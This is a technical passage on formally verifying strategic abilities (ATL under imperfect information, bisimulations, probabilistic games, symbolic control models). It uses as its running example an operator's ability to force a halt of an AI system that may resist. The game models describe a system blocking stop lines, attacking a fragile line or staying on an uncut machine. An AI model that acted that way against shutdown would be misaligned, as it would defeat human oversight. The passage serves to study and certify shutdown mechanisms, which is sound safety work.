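A player with full memory can use everything they have observed so far. Two histories are then indistinguishable to the player if they have the same length and look the same at every step, which in effect gives the player a clock.

Memory does not help in the two-machine game, because the operator has only one cut. It would help if the power came back after one step, the operator could cut it as often as they liked, and the system stayed on the machine it picked. An operator with memory could then cut machine 1 and then machine 2, while a memoryless operator would see the same thing at every step and have to keep cutting the same machine. In plain ATL, by contrast, memory makes no difference to what the operator can force. If the operator needs only a limited amount of memory, the modeller can build it into the states, for example as a logbook of the machines already tried. *Bisimulations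 for Verifying Strategic Abilities* justifies its use of memoryless strategies this way.

Zhang, Song and Chen (2018) point out that the usual definition applies these limits only to the coalition and gives everyone else full information and full memory. A claim that comes out true is therefore reliable, but one that comes out false may be false only because the definition gives the opponents powers they do not really have. Their paper, *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, instead specifies in the model what each player can see and remember. For a stop button, the usual definition errs on the safe side, and an AI system probably does know which machine it is running on.

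### From which states must the strategy work?

When a player is unsure of the state, there are three ways to read ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩:

- **Objective:** the strategy has to work from the actual state.
- **Subjective:** it has to work from every state that at least one member of *A* considers possible.
- **Common knowledge:** it has to work from every state that a chain of confusions connects to the actual one. One member cannot distinguish the actual state from a second state, another member cannot distinguish the second from a third, and so on.

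For a single operator, the subjective and common-knowledge readings coincide. In the two-machine game, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false at start under all three readings. At on1, the formula is objectively true because the strategy "cut 1" works from there, but it is subjectively false because the operator also considers on2 possible.

The truth of the halt claim, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, can depend on which reading is used. Suppose that the power comes back after each cut and that the system can switch machines at every step unless it has just lost power. The game starts in on1, but the operator does not know this. Under the objective reading the halt claim is true, because "cut 1" halts the system from on1 and "cut 2" halts it from on2. But no fixed plan of cuts guarantees a halt, because the system may always be on the other machine. The subjective reading correctly makes the claim false.

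More generally, the objective reading of "*A* can force halted in the next step" is equivalent to the plain ATL reading, because only the move in the actual state matters and uniformity only constrains how moves in different states relate to each other. A certificate for a stop button should therefore use the subjective or the common-knowledge reading. Jamroga and his co-authors also treat the subjective reading as standard, although some of the work below uses the objective reading because its definitions are simpler.

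### Two people who want to meet

With more than one operator, even the subjective reading can overstate what the operators are able to do. In their 2020 paper on the Hennessy-Milner property, Belardinelli and colleagues give an example in which two people want to meet. It is 3 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time. Person 1 does not know whether she is in London or Paris, and can go to the meeting now or wait an hour. Person 2 does not know whether London is on winter or summer time, and can go at 3 p.m. or 4 p.m. local time.

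| Actual situation | Choices that lead to a meeting | Who confuses it with what |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, winter | now and 4 p.m. | person 1, with London in winter |
| London, winter | now and 3 p.m.; wait and 4 p.m. | person 1, with Paris in winter; person 2, with London in summer |
| London, summer | now and 4 p.m. | person 2, with London in winter |

Suppose they are in Paris in winter. Under the subjective reading, their strategy has to work both there and in London in winter, which person 1 also considers possible. One strategy that works is for person 1 to go now in both cases, and for person 2 to go at 4 p.m. in Paris and at 3 p.m. in London. So the claim that they can meet is subjectively true.

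However, in London in winter, the strategy relies on person 2 going at 3 p.m. Person 2 would think that it might be summer, when going at 3 p.m. would fail, and so has good reason to choose 4 p.m. instead. Under the common-knowledge reading, the strategy has to work in all three situations. For it to work in Paris, person 1 must go now in both winter cases. For it to work in London in summer, person 2 must choose 4 p.m. in both London cases. They then miss each other in London in winter, so the claim is false.

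Two operators who must act together from separate control rooms may face the same problem. If they cannot talk to each other, their certificate should use the common-knowledge reading.

### What limited information costs

Model checking is still decidable for memoryless strategies. *I Would If I Could* (2026), which studies changes in the actions available to agents, summarizes the standard algorithm. The checker works through the ability claims from the innermost outward. For each one, it guesses a uniform strategy for the coalition, deletes the transitions that the strategy never uses, and runs an ordinary CTL check to test whether every remaining path achieves the goal.

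The guess makes the problem harder. In plain ATL, the checker can choose the operator's moves one state at a time, but with uniform strategies, a choice in one state also fixes the move in every state that looks the same to the operator. The problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems.

This result assumes that the model lists every state. In October 2026, He and colleagues settled the cost for compactly described models.

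| Formulas, with memoryless uniform strategies | Model lists every state | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| One-step claims, objective | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| One-step claims, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| ATL, either reading | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| ATL\*, either reading | PSPACE | Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete |
| Strategy Logic with knowledge operators | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

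NEXP is the class of problems where a program can check a guess in exponential time. It fits here because a strategy for a compactly described system may be an exponentially long table. Pᴺᴱˣᴾ allows a polynomial-time program to call a solver for NEXP problems repeatedly. An earlier paper had placed ATL and ATL\* in NEXP itself, which He et al. corrected. AEXP(poly) also allows exponential time, with a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for all". Under the objective reading, one-step claims are no harder to check than in plain ATL because they mean the same thing in both.

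#### Full memory and Turing machines

If players have limited information and full memory, no algorithm can check ATL in every case. Dima and Tiplea gave the first published proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011). Before that, researchers relied on an unpublished result by Yannakakis.

The proof turns any Turing machine into a game in which two players try to avoid an error state forever. At the beginning, a third player chooses either a cell on the machine's tape or the border between two neighbouring cells. The two players must then use their moves to report what happens there at every step of the computation, for example that the machine's head arrives in a certain state.

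Neither player knows exactly which place on the tape it is. One cannot distinguish a cell from the border on one side, and the other cannot distinguish it from the border on the opposite side. Uniformity so forces their reports about each cell to agree with their reports about its borders, and so on along the whole tape. To avoid the error, they must reproduce the machine's entire computation correctly. They can do this forever only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts. The strategies are easy to compute, so Dima and Tiplea attribute the undecidability mainly to what the players cannot see.

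#### Cases that remain decidable

The proof needs two players who are ignorant of different things. With a single operator, a checker can replace the model's states with sets of states that the operator considers possible. For example, if the power comes back after each cut and the system does not move, the operator starts with {on1, on2} and cuts machine 1. If the system is still running, the set shrinks to {on2}, and cutting machine 2 halts the system. In the original game, where the operator has only one cut, cutting machine 1 may lead straight to spent. The checker can solve the game over these sets as if the operator saw everything, but a model with *n* states can have up to 2ⁿ such sets, so the method takes exponential time.

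The problem is also decidable for some larger coalitions. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved this for *hierarchical observation*, where one can rank the players so that each sees everything the next one sees. A supervisor and a junior operator fit this pattern if the supervisor's screen includes everything on the junior operator's screen. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, in *An Abstraction-based Method for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, cite work showing that the problem is also decidable for certain systems in which all actions are public. A modeller can also limit how far back each player remembers.

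### Why alternating simulation is no longer enough

Two versions of the two-machine game can differ only in whether the operator sees which machine is running. Their states, moves and transitions are the same, so relating each state to itself gives an alternating bisimulation for every coalition. Yet only the operator who sees which machine is running can force a halt from start. An engineer who relied on this relation would wrongly certify the stop mechanism for the other operator.

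The proof of the preservation theorem fails at the step that copies the winning strategy. The counterpart of cut 1 in on1 is cut 1, and the counterpart of cut 2 in on2 is cut 2. Each is correct by itself, but together they do not form a uniform strategy.

The remedy is to match strategies for groups of states instead of single moves. The *neighbourhood* of a state contains every state linked to it by a chain in which some coalition member cannot tell each state from the next. A *partial strategy* gives the coalition's moves in one neighbourhood. It must be uniform, meaning that each member makes the same move in states that member cannot tell apart. A *strategy simulator* maps each partial strategy in a neighbourhood of the first model to a partial strategy in the corresponding neighbourhood of the second.

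For players with full memory, the relation connects histories rather than states. If it relates a history *h* of the first model to a history *h′* of the second, three conditions must hold:

1. The last states of *h* and *h′* have the same labels.
2. If a member of the coalition cannot distinguish *h′* from *k′*, then that member cannot distinguish *h* from some *k* that is related to *k′*.
3. Suppose the coalition follows a partial strategy in the first model and its assigned counterpart in the second. Then for every related pair *k* and *k′* in the two neighbourhoods, every possible next step from *k′* is related to a possible next step from *k*.

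The two versions of the game now fail the test, as they should. Suppose we relate on1 in the sighted version to on1 in the other version. The sighted operator can tell on1 from every other state, but the operator in the other version cannot tell on1 from on2, so condition 2 requires us to relate the sighted on1 to on2 as well. In the sighted version, cut 1 leads from on1 only to halted. To match it, the operator in the other version would need a single move that leads only to halted from both on1 and on2, and there is no such move.

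If such a relation exists in both directions, the two models satisfy the same ATL\* formulas about that coalition, under all three readings. As in plain ATL, one direction is enough to carry over a winning strategy. But these theorems cover only formulas that mention a single coalition, so to carry over the halt claim, the same relation also has to match every concrete step with an abstract one, as it did for an operator who sees the whole state.

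### An exact match that no program can test

Belardinelli and his co-authors also proved the converse for the common-knowledge reading. If two finite models satisfy the same formulas about a coalition, a relation of this kind exists between them. The converse is false for the objective and subjective readings. The counterexample has two players and a neighbourhood of four states. A single joint move succeeds from all four states in only one of the models, yet both models satisfy the same formulas about the pair. For a single operator, though, the subjective and common-knowledge readings are the same, so the converse holds for the subjective reading too.

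The proof uses a game between a challenger and a matcher, as for ordinary alternating simulation, but here each side has two players. One picks the partial strategies and sees only the current neighbourhoods, because with more information this player could choose strategies that are not uniform. The other picks the histories to compare and sees everything. The researchers show that one side always has a winning strategy. If it is the challenger's side, they turn its strategy into a formula that is true in one model and false in the other. The formula needs an extra operator, "yesterday", to refer to the labels one step earlier. They suspect that full ATL\* would not need this operator.

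However, no algorithm can decide whether two models are related in this way. The proof compares the Turing-machine game with a small game in which two players can avoid an error state only by playing "ok" at every step. The two games are bisimilar exactly when the Turing machine never halts. An engineer can therefore verify a proposed relation in particular cases, but cannot rely on a program to find one.

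For memoryless players, testing for a bisimulation is decidable but NP-hard. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* gives an upper bound of Σ₅ᵖ, a class of problems defined by up to five alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers. The paper concludes that engineers have to propose the smaller model themselves and check the relation by hand.

It also corrects an error in a 2017 version, whose definition of bisimulation was too weak. Suppose a control panel shows "first attempt" and then "second attempt". A memoryless operator can cut machine 1 on the first attempt and machine 2 on the second. If the panel just shows "attempt" both times, the operator would need to remember which machine they had already cut. Under the 2017 definition, two models that differ in this way could count as equivalent. The corrected definition also requires that any two states of one model related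 to the same state of the other belong to the same neighbourhood.

### ThreeBallot

The same paper applies the memoryless relation to ThreeBallot, a paper voting system that needs no cryptography. Each voter fills in three identical ballots, marking their chosen candidate on two and every other candidate on one. Officials count all the marks for a candidate and subtract the number of voters. Voters take home a copy of one ballot, which they can later look for on a public list.

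A voting system resists coercion if, whatever a coercer does, the voter can vote as they wish while appearing to obey. Whether the voter has this ability depends on what the coercer can see.

The researchers built three models. The first includes every arrangement of marks that fits a voter's choice. The second sorts a voter's three ballots into a fixed order, and the third also replaces the public list of ballots with a count of the votes. Both simplified models are bisimilar to the first, so any ATL\* claim about the relevant coalition has the same truth value in all three. With these reductions, the model checker MCMAS could handle five voters with two candidates, or three voters with four candidates. Earlier work with a different method had handled at most three voters and two candidates.

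These elections are tiny, and even the largest model leaves out the copy that voters take home. A coercer might well demand to see that copy, so we can infer little from the results about coercion in a real ThreeBallot election. They do show that a reduction verified by hand can make an otherwise infeasible check feasible.

### Lower and upper bounds

If the exact check is too slow, a faster one may still give a reliable answer. Jamroga and colleagues replace an ability claim with two that are easier to check, one that implies the original and one that the original implies. The original is true if the first claim is true, and false if the second is false.

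The easier claim is that every member of the coalition knows that the plain ATL claim holds. If an operator who sees the whole state cannot force a halt, neither can an operator who sees only part of it.

With limited information, the checker's loop for F, which grows a set outwards from the halted states, can give wrong answers because it may add two states that look the same to the operator but require different moves. For a single operator, it is enough to start the loop from the states where the operator *knows* that the system has halted. With several operators, the loop can still fail because the sets of states that each considers possible may overlap and require conflicting moves.

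Jamroga and his co-authors therefore make the loop add one whole neighbourhood at a time, and only if a single uniform strategy leads from every state in it to the current set. The strategy may take several steps, which helps when the players cannot notice every step. For a single operator, computing both bounds takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

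The method was compared with exact checking in MCMAS. In the voting example, a coercer tries to ensure that a voter either votes as told or is punished. In the bridge example, the declarer has to win an endgame without seeing the opponents' cards.

| Task | States | Both bounds | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, 2 voters | 225 | 0.02 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Coercion, 3 voters | 3,375 | 0.7 seconds | over 48 hours |
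| Coercion, 4 voters | 50,625 | 38 seconds | over 48 hours |
| Bridge, 2 cards each | 310 | 0.02 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Bridge, 4 cards each | 534,722 | under 4 minutes | over 48 hours |
| Bridge, 5 cards each (one deal) | 2,443,467 | about 77 hours | over 48 hours |

The two bounds agreed in every case in the table, so the answers were conclusive. When the declarer was absent-minded and did not see the cards until the end of each trick, the bounds agreed in 90% of deals with two cards each and 80% with three. The researchers expect more disagreement with decks of more than 20 cards. The method does not help on two older benchmarks, because their players forget their own earlier moves. For a false claim about coercion, the exact check was already fast, taking 0.12 seconds for 50,625 states.

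The two bounds give different answers on the two-machine game. An operator who sees the whole state can force a halt from start, so the easier claim is true. The loop never adds the neighbourhood {on1, on2}, so the harder claim is false. This leaves the question open but does not lead to a false certificate, because an engineer would issue a certificate only if the harder claim were true.

### Merging what the operators cannot tell apart

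A related method simplifies the model instead of the formula. It is designed for players with full memory, for whom the exact problem is undecidable. The method merges each neighbourhood into a single abstract state, which the coalition can observe exactly. A strategy for the abstract model makes one choice for the whole neighbourhood, so it is uniform in the original model. Checking the abstract model is decidable, but the result can be "unknown" instead of true or false.

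Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone introduced a method that uses may and must transitions, as three-valued abstraction does for players who see the whole state. For formulas that mention one coalition, answers of true and false carry over to the original model. Belardinelli and Malvone, in *A Three-valued Approach to Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, added a way to find the abstract state that causes an "unknown" answer. They build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the goal has no definite value, and use it to guide the refinement.

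Under their definitions, the two-machine game evaluates to unknown. From the merged state, cutting machine 1 leads to halted in one case and to spent in the other, so the abstract model guarantees neither result. For a single operator, the method that tracks sets of possible states gives the exact answer.

Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022), in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, implemented the procedure on top of MCMAS and tested it on 7,000 random models. They built these by extending a small railway example that they knew required refinement, because most purely random models were too easy. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states.

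They also compared their tool with an older method that keeps the players' limited information but lets them remember only a fixed number of steps. The test claim was about whether voters can avoid punishment by a coercer who waits several steps before deciding. The claim was false.

| Voters | Steps the coercer waits | Merging neighbourhoods | Limited memory, 7 to 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 135 seconds | 3 to 18 seconds |
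| 2 | 10 | 144 seconds | over 2 hours |
| 3 | 6 | 58 minutes | 8 seconds to 25 minutes |
| 3 | 10 | 65 minutes | over 2 hours |

The older method was faster when the coercer decided early, but it failed to finish when the wait was longer. The user must also choose its memory limit in advance. It returned "unknown" when the wait was eight steps and the limit was seven. The newer tool was slow partly because it lists every transition of the model explicitly. It did not need any refinement in these tests, so they provide little evidence of how well refinement works on larger systems.

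## Deadlines, chance and continuous quantities

A halt that takes a year still satisfies ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, because F ("eventually") sets no deadline. A useful certificate therefore limits the number of steps before the halt. The certificate also needs a probability if chance plays a part, and a margin of error if the machine has continuous quantities such as speed or temperature.

### Deadlines

The step-bounded claim ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F≤*k* halted means that the operator has a strategy under which the machine halts within *k* steps, whatever the system does. The halt claim with a deadline is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F≤*k* halted.

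To check it, a program runs the usual loop for F and stops after *k* rounds, since the round in which a state joins gives the number of steps the operator may need from that state. The loop took two rounds for the version of design A where a cut line reconnects by itself, so the claim is true there for *k* = 2 and false for *k* = 1. An engineer with no particular deadline in mind can let the loop finish and note the last round in which a reachable state joined.

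In a model with *n* states, an operator who can eventually force a halt can do so within *n* − 1 steps, but this bound offers little reassurance when the model has a million states.

Alternating simulation preserves deadlines. For *k* = 2, the bounded claim is equivalent to halted ∨ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X(halted ∨ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted), which is a positive op-formula, and larger values of *k* add more layers. The relation matches steps one for one, so *k* stays the same.

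This changes if one abstract step stands for several concrete ones. Suppose each abstract step covers at most *m* concrete steps, the operator commits to one move for the whole abstract step, and a halted machine stays halted. A proof that the operator can force a halt within *k* abstract steps then guarantees a halt within *k* · *m* concrete steps of the start of an abstract step. If an emergency arises just after an abstract step has begun, the operator may have to wait up to *m* − 1 concrete steps for the next one. With *k* = 3 and *m* = 100, the deadline is therefore 99 + 300 = 399 concrete steps after the emergency. If an abstract step means "finish the current task" and tasks can be arbitrarily long, the proof gives no deadline.

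Fairness constraints give no deadline either. An engineer who used one to prove that the slow system halts has to get the deadline from the decreasing measure that underlies the constraint.

### The two-line game

Suppose the operator can send the stop signal on line 1 or line 2, and the system can block one of the lines at the same moment. If the operator picks the line the system left open, the machine halts. Otherwise both try again.

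The operator cannot force a halt with the strategies we have used so far, which fix the next line in advance for every history. For any such strategy, some system strategy blocks the chosen line every time. The system cannot prevent a halt either, because every fixed blocking plan fails against some operator strategy that uses the other line. So ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted and ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩G ¬halted are both false.

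If the operator tosses a fair coin before each try, and the system cannot see or predict the coin, the system blocks the right line with probability 1/2 whatever it does. The operator therefore succeeds within *n* tries with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 99.9% for *n* = 10. No operator strategy can guarantee a higher probability, because the system can toss a fair coin too.

A failed ATL check on a stop button therefore doesn't show that the system can keep the machine running. An engineer who rejected the two-line design because it failed the check would reject a button that halts the machine within ten tries 999 times out of 1,000. Letting the operator send on both lines at once would still be better, because that halts the machine immediately.

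The 99.9% figure depends on the coin being fair and unpredictable. If the operator picks line 1 nine times out of ten, the system can always block line 1, and each try succeeds with probability 1/10. Ten tries then give only a 65% chance of a halt, and reaching 99.9% takes 66 tries. If the system can read the operator's random number generator, the probability of a halt is zero. The calculated probability also drops to zero if we convert the game into a turn-based one, as the fast ATL algorithm does, because the system then sees the operator's choice before it blocks a line. The conversion is therefore safe for checking plain ATL claims about the operator, but not for calculating probabilities.

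Chance doesn't help in every game. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, give a test that looks at each state's table of moves and results separately. A table passes if, however its results are marked as good or bad for the operator, either some operator move leads only to good results or some system move leads only to bad ones. If all the tables pass and nothing happens by chance, one side always has a winning strategy without random moves. The two-line game's table fails, but all the tables in designs A, B and C pass, so in design B, where the operator cannot force a halt, the system can prevent one.

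Hidden information can also leave both sides with a chance of winning. In the game with two machines and one switch, an operator who cuts a random machine succeeds with probability 1/2, and a system that picks its machine at random survives with probability at least 1/2. *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (2008) proves that in games where one side tries to reach a target and both may see only part of the state, either one side can win with probability 1 or each can secure a positive probability of winning.

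### A button that works with any probability below 1

Zhang and Pang describe a game that one player can win with any probability below 1, but not with probability 1. We can read it as a stop button with a fragile line. At each step the operator holds or sends, and the system stays quiet or attacks the line:

| | System stays quiet | System attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator holds | nothing changes | an alarm halts the machine |
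| Operator sends | the machine halts | the line is lost for good |

An operator who never sends can wait forever, because the system can stay quiet. Suppose instead that the operator sends with probability 1/1,000 at every step. If the system attacks at some step, it destroys the line with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise sets off the alarm. If it never attacks, the operator will eventually send. The machine therefore halts with probability at least 99.9%. A smaller probability of sending brings this closer to 100%, but no strategy can guarantee 100%, because any strategy that sometimes sends gives the system a moment when an attack may succeed.

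A more cautious operator waits longer. If the system stays quiet, an operator who sends with probability 1/1,000 at each step waits 1,000 steps on average. With a deadline of *n* steps, the highest probability of halting that the operator can guarantee is *n*/(*n* + 1), achieved by sending with probability 1/(*j* + 1) when *j* steps remain.

| Deadline | Two lines, fair coin | Two lines, 9-to-1 coin | Fragile line |
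|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 steps | 99.9% | 65% | 91% |
| 100 steps | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

With no deadline, all three columns approach 100%, which is another reason to state one.

A best strategy always exists for a claim with a deadline, as Zhang and Pang show. Without a deadline, there may be no best strategy, only strategies that come as close as we like to the best value. According to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012), both players in a turn-based game have best strategies that need neither memory nor randomness, so this difficulty comes from simultaneous moves.

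### Probabilistic ATL and PRISM-games

*Probabilistic ATL* adds a probability to each ability claim. The formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩P≥0.99[F≤10 halted] means that the operator has a strategy, possibly a random one, under which the machine halts within ten steps with probability at least 0.99, whatever the other players do. The model may also contain chance, with a joint move leading to a probability distribution over next states, so the modeller doesn't have to treat an accident as a hostile player's move.

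Suppose the relay behind the button ignores 1% of presses, and an ignored press has the same effect as waiting. If we model the relay as an opponent, it can ignore every press, so ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false in both design A and design C. If we model it with probabilities instead, the two designs give different results. In design C, any cut halts the machine, so the system does best to keep working, and two presses halt the machine with probability 99.99%. In design A, the system can cut the line at the moment of the first press. If the relay ignores that press, the line stays cut, so the operator's chance of forcing a halt never exceeds 99%, however long the deadline.

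PRISM-games is a model checker for claims of this kind. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended it to games with simultaneous moves. The paper's example of a guarantee, which is close to ours, is that a vehicle's control software can always stop the vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99, whatever other road users do. The tool's logic, rPATL, can also express claims about expected quantities. In the two-line game, for instance, the operator can keep the expected number of tries to at most two.

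For a claim with a deadline, the tool works backwards from the last step. At each state, it lists the probability of success for every combination of moves, then solves that one-step game by linear programming. In the two-line game, let *v* be the probability of success with one try fewer. If the lines differ, the operator has succeeded, and if they match, the probability is *v*. The operator does best by choosing a line with a fair coin, which gives a probability of (1 + *v*)/2. The probability is 0 with no tries, so it is 1/2 with one try, 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three. This computation is exact for a fixed deadline. For "eventually", the tool repeats the step until the values settle and returns an approximation.

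In rock-paper-scissors, one of the worked examples, neither player can force a win in plain ATL. But either player can win a round before the other with probability 1/2 by choosing each option with probability 1/3. Earlier versions of PRISM-games required players to take turns, which would distort games like this one. In a turn-based version of the two-line game, the operator succeeds with probability 0 or 1, depending only on who moves last.

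Kwiatkowska and colleagues also model players whose goals don't directly conflict, such as two users who share a wireless channel and each have enough energy for one transmission. If both send at once, interference reduces the probability of success to *q*. If the users only want their messages to get through, one waits for the other and both succeed with probability 1. If each wants to be among the first to send, they send together and succeed with probability *q*. Urgent stop signals resemble this second case, which is a good reason to give them a dedicated channel.

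All these numbers depend on estimates that may be wrong, such as the relay's failure rate. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* therefore concentrates on claims that something happens with probability 1 or with positive probability, which small errors in the estimates don't affect. Repeated pressing halts the machine with probability 1 in design C for any failure rate below 100%, but in design A only if the rate is zero. These claims don't include a deadline, so an engineer may also want the numerical ones.

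### Carrying a probability over to another model

Zhang and Pang adapted alternating simulation to games with chance. Their *probabilistic alternating simulation* has the same order of quantifiers as the ordinary relation, but players may choose moves at random, and the last step compares distributions over states instead of single states. Related states must still have the same labels.

Two distributions match if we can split the probability of each state in the first among related states in the second so that the totals agree. Suppose a step of the abstract model leads to halted with probability 0.9 and to run with probability 0.1. A concrete step that leads to halted with probability 0.9, to idle with 0.04 and to busy with 0.06 matches it if run is related to both idle and busy. A concrete step that leads to halted with probability 0.95 does not match, even though it is better for the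 operator, because 0.05 of run's probability would have to go to halted, which is not related to run.

An engineer can avoid this problem by giving the abstract system more choices. If the real relay fails on between 0% and 1% of presses, the abstract system can choose between a relay that never fails and one that fails on 1% of presses. By mixing the two choices at random, it can reproduce any rate in between. The proof then covers every relay in that range, so the engineer doesn't need to know the exact rate.

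For the operator, the relation preserves formulas of probabilistic ATL that meet these conditions:

- ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ is the only coalition operator.
- "Not" stands only directly before propositions.
- Every probability bound has the form "more than" or "at least".
- If an "until" or "eventually" has no deadline, its bound has the form "more than".

The last condition is needed because of games like the one with the fragile line. The proof shows that the operator's best value in the second model is no lower than in the first. If the first value is above 0.99, a strategy that comes close enough to the best value in the second model also achieves more than 0.99. If the bound is "at least 0.99", the best value may be exactly 0.99, and there may be no strategy that reaches it. With a deadline, a best strategy exists, so "at least" is safe. The outer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ of the halt claim needs the same extra condition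 as before, that every concrete step has an abstract counterpart.

### Speeds, temperatures and other continuous quantities

The speed of a robot arm and the temperature of a motor can each take infinitely many values. Control engineers replace such a system with a *symbolic model*, in which each state stands for a region of values. Exact agreement between the model and the system is usually too strict a requirement, so the comparison allows a small error.

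Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, defined *alternating approximate bisimulation* for control systems. One player chooses the control inputs and the other chooses the disturbances, such as wind or friction. The definition keeps the conditions on moves from alternating bisimulation, but requires related states to have measured values that differ by at most ε rather than equal labels. The one-way version, approximate alternating simulation, is enough to transfer a controller from the model to the system.

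Their example shows why the disturbance needs its own player. A quantity *x* starts at 0 and changes at the rate −2*x* + 2*uv*. The controller picks *u* between 1 and 2, and the disturbance *v* lies between 0.4 and 1. (The formula in the paper has *uv*, but the paper's results fit 2*uv*.) The model has three states, for the values 0, 1 and 2, and ε is 0.6. The goal is to leave the state for 0 within one unit of time.

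| Controller's choice | *x* if *v* = 1 | *x* if *v* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| *u* = 1 | 0.865 | 0.346 |
| *u* = 2 | 1.73 | 0.692 |

The state for 0 covers values up to 0.6. Ordinary and alternating approximate bisimulation differ in the same way as CTL and ATL. The ordinary version accepts both choices of *u*, because each works for some disturbance. The alternating version requires a choice that works for every disturbance, so it accepts only *u* = 2.

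#### Shrinking the halt region

Suppose an arm counts as halted if its speed is at most 5 cm/s, and ε is 2 cm/s. When the model's speed is 5, the real arm may still be moving at 7. The engineer should therefore prove that the operator can bring the model down to 3, which guarantees that the real arm is at 5 or below. In general, the proof should use a smaller halt region, containing only the values for which every value within ε is in the original region. If ε were 6, this smaller region would be empty and the engineer would need a more precise model. A region that the arm must avoid has to be enlarged by ε.

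Zhang and Zhu (2012), in *A Modal Characterization of Alternating Approximate Bisimilarity*, express the relation in logical terms. They add to ATL the operator ⟨ε⟩*p*, meaning "the observed value is within ε of *p*". If the symbolic model satisfies a specification under some controller, the real system can satisfy a looser specification, which they show how to derive. Shrinking the halt region reverses this step, as we start with the specification we want for the real system and choose a model specification whose looser version matches it.

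The errors add up if an engineer simplifies a model more than once. Zhang and Zhu give an example with the values 1, 2 and 3. With an allowed error of 1, 1 matches 2 and 2 matches 3, but 1 doesn't match 3. After two simplifications with errors ε₁ and ε₂, the halt region has to shrink by ε₁ + ε₂.

#### Which systems have such a model

Pola and Tabuada proved that a suitable model exists for any ε above zero if the inputs come from a closed and bounded range and the system is *incrementally stable*. A system is incrementally stable if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other over time, wherever they start. The model's states are points on a grid, so a bounded region contains finitely many of them.

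Stability prevents rounding errors from building up. In the example above, one unit of time shrinks any difference between two runs to about 14% of its size. An error of 0.6 becomes 0.08, and rounding to the nearest grid point adds at most 0.5. With another 0.01 for approximating the inputs, the total is 0.59, still below 0.6. In an unstable system, such as one where *x* grows at the rate *x*, differences grow exponentially and no grid is fine enough. The theorem only guarantees that a model exists, but *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems affected by disturbances* (2012) shows how to construct one for nonlinear systems.

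Each step of these models lasts a fixed time τ, so a deadline of *k* steps is a deadline of *k*τ seconds, or just under (*k* + 1)τ if the emergency arises between two steps. The relation compares values only at the ends of steps, so the arm's behaviour between them requires a separate argument, for example one based on a limit on how fast its speed can change.

### Controllers that use the same moves

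A controller that relies on alternating simulation has to translate each move in the abstract strategy into a concrete one. The translation may depend on the exact concrete state, and the controller may also have to keep track of the abstract run. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) avoids both the translation and the tracking by requiring the controller to use the same move in the abstract and concrete models.

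A *feedback refinement relation* pairs every concrete state with at least one abstract state. *Barrier Function-based Distributed Symbolic Controller for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) gives two conditions for each pair:

1. Every move available in the abstract state is also available in the concrete one.
2. If the controller makes such a move, every abstract state paired with a possible concrete result is a possible result in the abstract model.

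The controller then measures the concrete state, finds an abstract state paired with it, and plays the abstract strategy's move for that state. It only needs to know which region the system is in. For the halt claim, we again require that "halted" be true in both paired states or in neither.

*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) points out that these relations are a special case of alternating simulation, so they hold between fewer pairs of models. They rule out the earlier match between designs C and A, in which the operator of A had to press whenever the strategy for C required waiting. This is an advantage for a stop button, because the operators' manual can use the strategy exactly as the model checker found it. The four-step construction of an abstract model already meets both conditions, because the operator answers each abstract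 move with the same concrete move.

The conditions are necessary for this simple way of running the controller. The 2015 paper proves that if every controller for the abstract model works on the concrete system when connected this way, the relation must be a feedback refinement relation.

### Making a model as small as possible

Gleizer and colleagues went on to ask how small a finite model can become if the original and the reduced model only have to simulate each other. Their algorithm first computes which states simulate which, and then:

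1. merges states that simulate each other;
2. deletes a controller's move if another move is at least as good;
3. deletes an opponent's reply if another reply is better for the opponent;
4. deletes states that the game can no longer reach.

They proved that the result is the smallest equivalent model and that it is unique except for the names of its states and moves. The running time grows at most as the square of the number of transitions.

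They tested it on control systems that share one communication channel, where a scheduler has to prevent two of them from transmitting at once. Reducing each system's model before combining them makes the combined model much smaller. The table shows how long it took, with each of two versions of the model, to find that six systems could not share the channel.

| | Coarser model | Finer model |
|---|---|---|
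| States before and after | 518 → 11 | 683 → 587 |
| Transitions before and after | 1,879 → 21 | 2,412 → 2,126 |
| Time to reduce the model | 8 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Scheduling check before and after | 15.4 minutes → 84 milliseconds | 35.5 minutes → 28.1 minutes |

The finer model leaves less to chance and to the opponent, so the algorithm finds fewer replies to delete.

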